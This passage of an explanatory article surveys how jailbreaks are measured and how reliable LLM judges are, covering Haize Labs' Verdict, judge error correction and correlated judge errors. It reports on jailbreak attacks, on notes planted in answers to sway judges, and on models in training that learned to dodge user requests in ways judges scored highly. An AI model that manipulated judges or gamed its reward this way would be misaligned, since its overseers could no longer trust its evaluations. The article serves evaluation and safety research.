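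Comparing a jailbroken model's answers with what existing tools provide is a much better way to judge jailbreaks than counting them. But if those tools include a rival's model that anyone can jailbreak for $58, a serious failure could look minor because the same help is available elsewhere. Raters should instead compare the answers with what other models provide when their safeguards work.

Jailbreaking may also make a model's answers worse. In 2024, Haize Labs' team noticed that one of its own attacks significantly lowered models' scores on a test of general knowledge. Gleave cited a study from ETH Zurich in which jailbreaking cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, but also newer research from Anthropic in which the loss almost vanished in recent models. Developers therefore should not count on jailbreaks to make a model's help useless.

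FAR.AI's results don't settle this question either. Timm and colleagues required answers to be relevant and specific enough to act on, but did not check whether the instructions were correct or would have improved an attacker's chances. They plan to test more of this in later versions of the leaderboard. For now, $58 is the price of getting Grok 4.5 to answer most of the harmful requests in at least one subject in detail, and some of those answers may be wrong.

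## Can one model reliably judge another?

An LLM judge can be right about most replies and still badly misestimate how often a system fails. Haizing relies on a judge to guide the search and to count the failures. Haize Labs tried to make judges more reliable with Verdict, which combines several model calls into one judge, and later by training its own judges.

### Why a good judge can mislead

Suppose a tester collects 1,000 replies, 20 of them harmful. The judge correctly flags 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 4% of the rest.

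| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 39 | 941 | 980 |
| Total | 57 | 943 | 1,000 |

About two thirds of the flags are false alarms, and the tester would report a failure rate of 5.7% when the true rate is 2%. Even a low error rate on harmless replies produces many false alarms, because they outnumber harmful replies 49 to 1.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that statisticians devised in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

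true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

Here that gives (5.72% − 4%) ÷ (90% − 4%), which is 2%. The tester has to estimate the two error rates from a sample that people have labelled, and when harm is rare, small errors in these estimates change the result a lot. An estimated false-alarm rate of 3% would give 3.1%, and one of 5% would give 0.8%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends publishing the judge's error rates with confidence intervals. It also warns that when two models score almost the same, a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

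With only 57 flagged replies, it is safer for people to read them all, as they did for Haize Labs' October 2024 paper. That removes the false alarms but doesn't recover the two harmful replies the judge missed.

False alarms build up when an attack gets many tries. If the judge has an independent 4% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless reply, then after 20 tries it will flag at least one reply for 56% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The real figure should be lower, since a judge is unlikely to mistake a plain refusal for harmful help, but the measured attack success rate would still be too high.

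*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in real jailbreak tests. The researchers attacked four open-weight models and had people label 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 of them, or 22%, harmful (the paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies). In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

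The team also tested four other safety judges on a balanced selection of these replies, and the judges did little better than chance. They could still be useful on ordinary replies, because the test included only cases that another judge had already flagged. They were also fairly old by 2026. But a search produces this kind of difficult case, since it keeps whatever the judge flags. A haizing run with a poor judge could use much of its computation to find the judge's mistakes.

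### How Verdict works

*VERDICT* (Kalra and Tang, 2025) introduced the library in February 2025. Nimit Kalra and Tang both listed Haize Labs as their affiliation, and Liu is not an author. They argued that a single model call is an unreliable judge because it can favour an answer for its position or tone, and often gives little indication of how certain the judgment is. They proposed using more computation for each judgment.

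Verdict's basic component is a unit, which usually makes one call to a model. Each unit has a prompt, a model, and a scale, such as 1 to 5 or "safe" and "unsafe". Its schemas specify the kinds of data it takes in and gives out. Verdict checks that the output of one unit fits the input of the next, so a judge is less likely to break because a model replied in the wrong format.

Developers arrange units in layers, and each layer passes its results to the next. Some units produce arguments for opposing sides of a question, and a later unit decides between them. Others check an earlier judgment or combine several scores by taking the average, median or maximum.

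Verdict can also compute a score from token probabilities. A model that has to answer with a number from 1 to 5 gives each number a probability before it picks one. If it gives 3 and 4 a probability of 50% each, the number it picks doesn't show the even split. Averaging the numbers, weighted by their probabilities, gives 3.5.

Suppose the shop from the earlier example uses a small Verdict judge to check for refund promises. A customer complains about a broken kettle, and the bot replies, "I've told the team, and you should see the money by Friday." The first unit writes a short analysis of the exchange, noting that the bot mentioned the staff but also gave a date for payment. Two judge units then read the analysis and rate how strongly the reply promises a refund, from 1 to 5. One assigns a probability of 10% to 3, 60% to 4 and 30% to 5, for a score of 4.2. The other scores the reply 3.1.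 A final unit averages the two scores to get 3.65, and the shop flags the reply because it scored above 3.

An obvious weak point in the design is that both judges read the same analysis. If the first unit misses the date, the judges may well miss it too.

### The three tests

Kalra and Tang tried Verdict on three public test sets, using a different arrangement of units for each.

| Test | Verdict | GPT-4o alone | Best other model listed |
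|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 96.44% | 96.00% | o1, 96.00% |
| JudgeBench | 63.55% | 56.57% | o1-preview, 75.43% |
| ExpertQA | 79.17% | 64.67% | o1, 69.91% |

XSTest has 250 safe prompts that can look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts. Verdict used one reasoning unit, two judges and an average, much like the shop's judge. Its lead over GPT-4o and o1 is two prompts out of 450, which could easily be luck. The score is also a poor guide to false alarms when harm is rare. The judge in the invented example would score 93% on XSTest's mix of prompts, yet most of its flags in the batch of 1,000 replies were wrong.

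In JudgeBench, a judge chooses the correct answer from a pair, on subjects such as mathematics and coding. Four Verdict units argued for and against each answer, and a fifth decided. All five used GPT-4o, so GPT-4o alone is a fair comparison. Verdict scored seven points higher, which means it judged about 24 more of the 350 pairs correctly. Kalra and Tang wrote that Verdict came second only to the o1 models, but their table also shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly ahead, at 64.29%.

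Verdict's largest gain came on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts in fields such as medicine and law. The judge had to decide whether an AI system's answer was factual. Verdict ran three copies of a judge that explained its decision, had another unit check each one, and took the highest of the three results. A version built on the cheaper GPT-4o mini scored 67.72%, which beat the full GPT-4o working alone.

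Combining calls evidently helped in 2025, at least with facts and correctness, but the reason is less clear. The other models' scores on ExpertQA came from a public leaderboard, so some of the gain could be due to Verdict's prompts. Kalra and Tang also did not compare their designs with simpler ways of using the same number of calls, such as taking a vote among five GPT-4o answers to the same question. None of the three tests included text written to mislead the judge.

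### Newer judges

Newer models have since beaten these scores. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested newer models on the same 350 JudgeBench pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.7% and GPT-5.6 scored 93.1%, both with reasoning switched on. A developer who wants to know which of two answers is correct would do far better with one call to either model than with Verdict's original five calls to GPT-4o.

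Kalra and Tang's main idea, that judges should do more work before deciding, has held up better than their numbers. Reasoning models do that work within a single call. Subramanian found that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, scored 65.6% when it answered immediately and 84.0% when it could reason first.

Combining models can still save a lot of money. Subramanian tested 14 "decision models", which give probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing text. When GPT-5.6 wrote one reference answer for each question, 11 of the 14 scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench. In a harder task, picking the best of 16 answers, this approach cost about half a cent per question with a decision model called Jev, compared with about eight cents for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. The reference answer helps because it gives the cheap judge information it would otherwise lack.

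Good judges can also resist some manipulation. Subramanian edited the wrong answer in each pair to include a note addressed to the judge. The note overturned 0.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's correct verdicts, but 49% of those from the most vulnerable decision model and 77% of those from Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning. Several decision models did as well as Opus, so a judge's type is a poor guide to how easily text can fool it. This was one simple attack, and a determined attacker would try others. Still, any company that uses a model to judge text from the public should run at least this test on it.

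### When judges make the same mistakes

Asking several judges helps most when they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much independent evidence a group of judges provides with the formula

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, ten judges count as ten, and if r is 1, they count as one.

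GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on 400 comparisons. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together counted as only about 1.4 independent judges, even though three rival companies made them. Ten weaker judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, counted as about 3.5. But their majority vote was right only 60% of the time on the same comparisons, against 93% for the three leading models.

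Kohli (2026) reached a similar result in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine judges from seven model families. Each judge answered questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had already labelled every question. The majority vote beat the best single judge by only 0.2 points on one set of questions and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the other two. On the first set, the judges were wrong about 9% of the time even when all nine agreed. A group still has some value for a developer who doesn't know which judge is best, but using a few hundred labelled examples to find out is probably more worthwhile than adding more judges.

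Repeated calls to one model should share even more errors than different models do. Hossain and colleagues did not test that directly, but they came close by training two copies of the same model with different random seeds. The copies' errors had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Verdict's three copies of GPT-4o on ExpertQA were therefore much less useful than three independent judges would have been. They could correct careless slips, which may occur on one call and not the next, but could do little about a fact that GPT-4o gets wrong every time.

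Shared errors are a particular concern in red-teaming. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its safety judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong, and averaging their scores did not solve the problem. Agreement between judges is therefore a poor reason to skip human checks. The paper also recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request before concluding that an attack works.

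### Training models with a judge

Kalra and Tang also proposed using Verdict judges to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a reward for each, and learns to produce more like those that earned high rewards. When software cannot check the answers, as with condolence letters, a judge's score can serve as the reward. Tang has since become interested in judges that write their own criteria for each task and explain their assessments, according to AI Engineer's *Leonard Tang*.

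TournO is Haize Labs' method for this kind of training. AI Engineer reports that it combines a score for each answer with the results of small tournaments between answers. Comparisons are useful when scores are too close together. For example, a judge might give four condolence letters 7 out of 10 each but rank one clearly higher when comparing them side by side. Individual scores remain useful because a tournament has a winner even when all four letters are terrible. TournO adjusts the balance between the two to reduce overfitting, which in this setting usually means learning the judge's quirks instead of the task. AI Engineer gives no test results, so it is unclear how well this works. Others have had similar ideas. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, used tournament rewards for long-form writing.

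Haize Labs has published much more about MJ1, a judge that compares answers containing images. In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) trained it to describe the images first, then check each answer's claims against those descriptions, and then give scores. They wanted to stop it from judging by the text alone, because models tend to pay less attention to images as they write more.

The training also dealt with position bias. At first the model chose the first answer about twice as often as the second, although each was equally likely to be right. Kumar and colleagues added a reward for choosing the same answer when the order was reversed, and the imbalance almost disappeared. MJ1 scored 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a test with 4,000 comparisons. They reported scores of 70% to 76% for leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. MJ1 beat the best of these only narrowly, but it is much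 smaller and should be cheap to run.

A consistent judge can still be wrong, since it can prefer the same wrong answer whichever order the answers appear in. Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that a model might similarly earn the reward through "consistency theater", inventing descriptions that fit together but have little to do with the images. They thought this would be difficult but did not rule it out.

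A larger risk is that the model in training may learn to score well with the judge without doing the task. Yixin Liu (not Richard Liu), Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta and Yale in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, used the small judges to train other models, and had the stronger judge score the results. When the small judges did not reason, the rewards they gave kept rising while the stronger judge's scores began to fall.

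Judges that reasoned only appeared to solve the problem. The stronger judge gave the trained models high scores too, but when the team read the answers, it found that the models had learned to avoid the user's request in a way that judges rated highly. This worked even though the team had added an instruction to the judges' prompt to prevent such answers. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, also rated them highly. On a creative-writing test that GPT-4.1 judged, a small Llama model won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several much stronger models.

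Tournaments may not prevent this, because an answer that fools a judge when scored alone could also win a comparison. When Yixin Liu and colleagues used judges that compared pairs of answers, the small Llama model again outscored leading models. A second judge also missed the trick, so a developer who trains a model this way needs people to read some of its answers during training.
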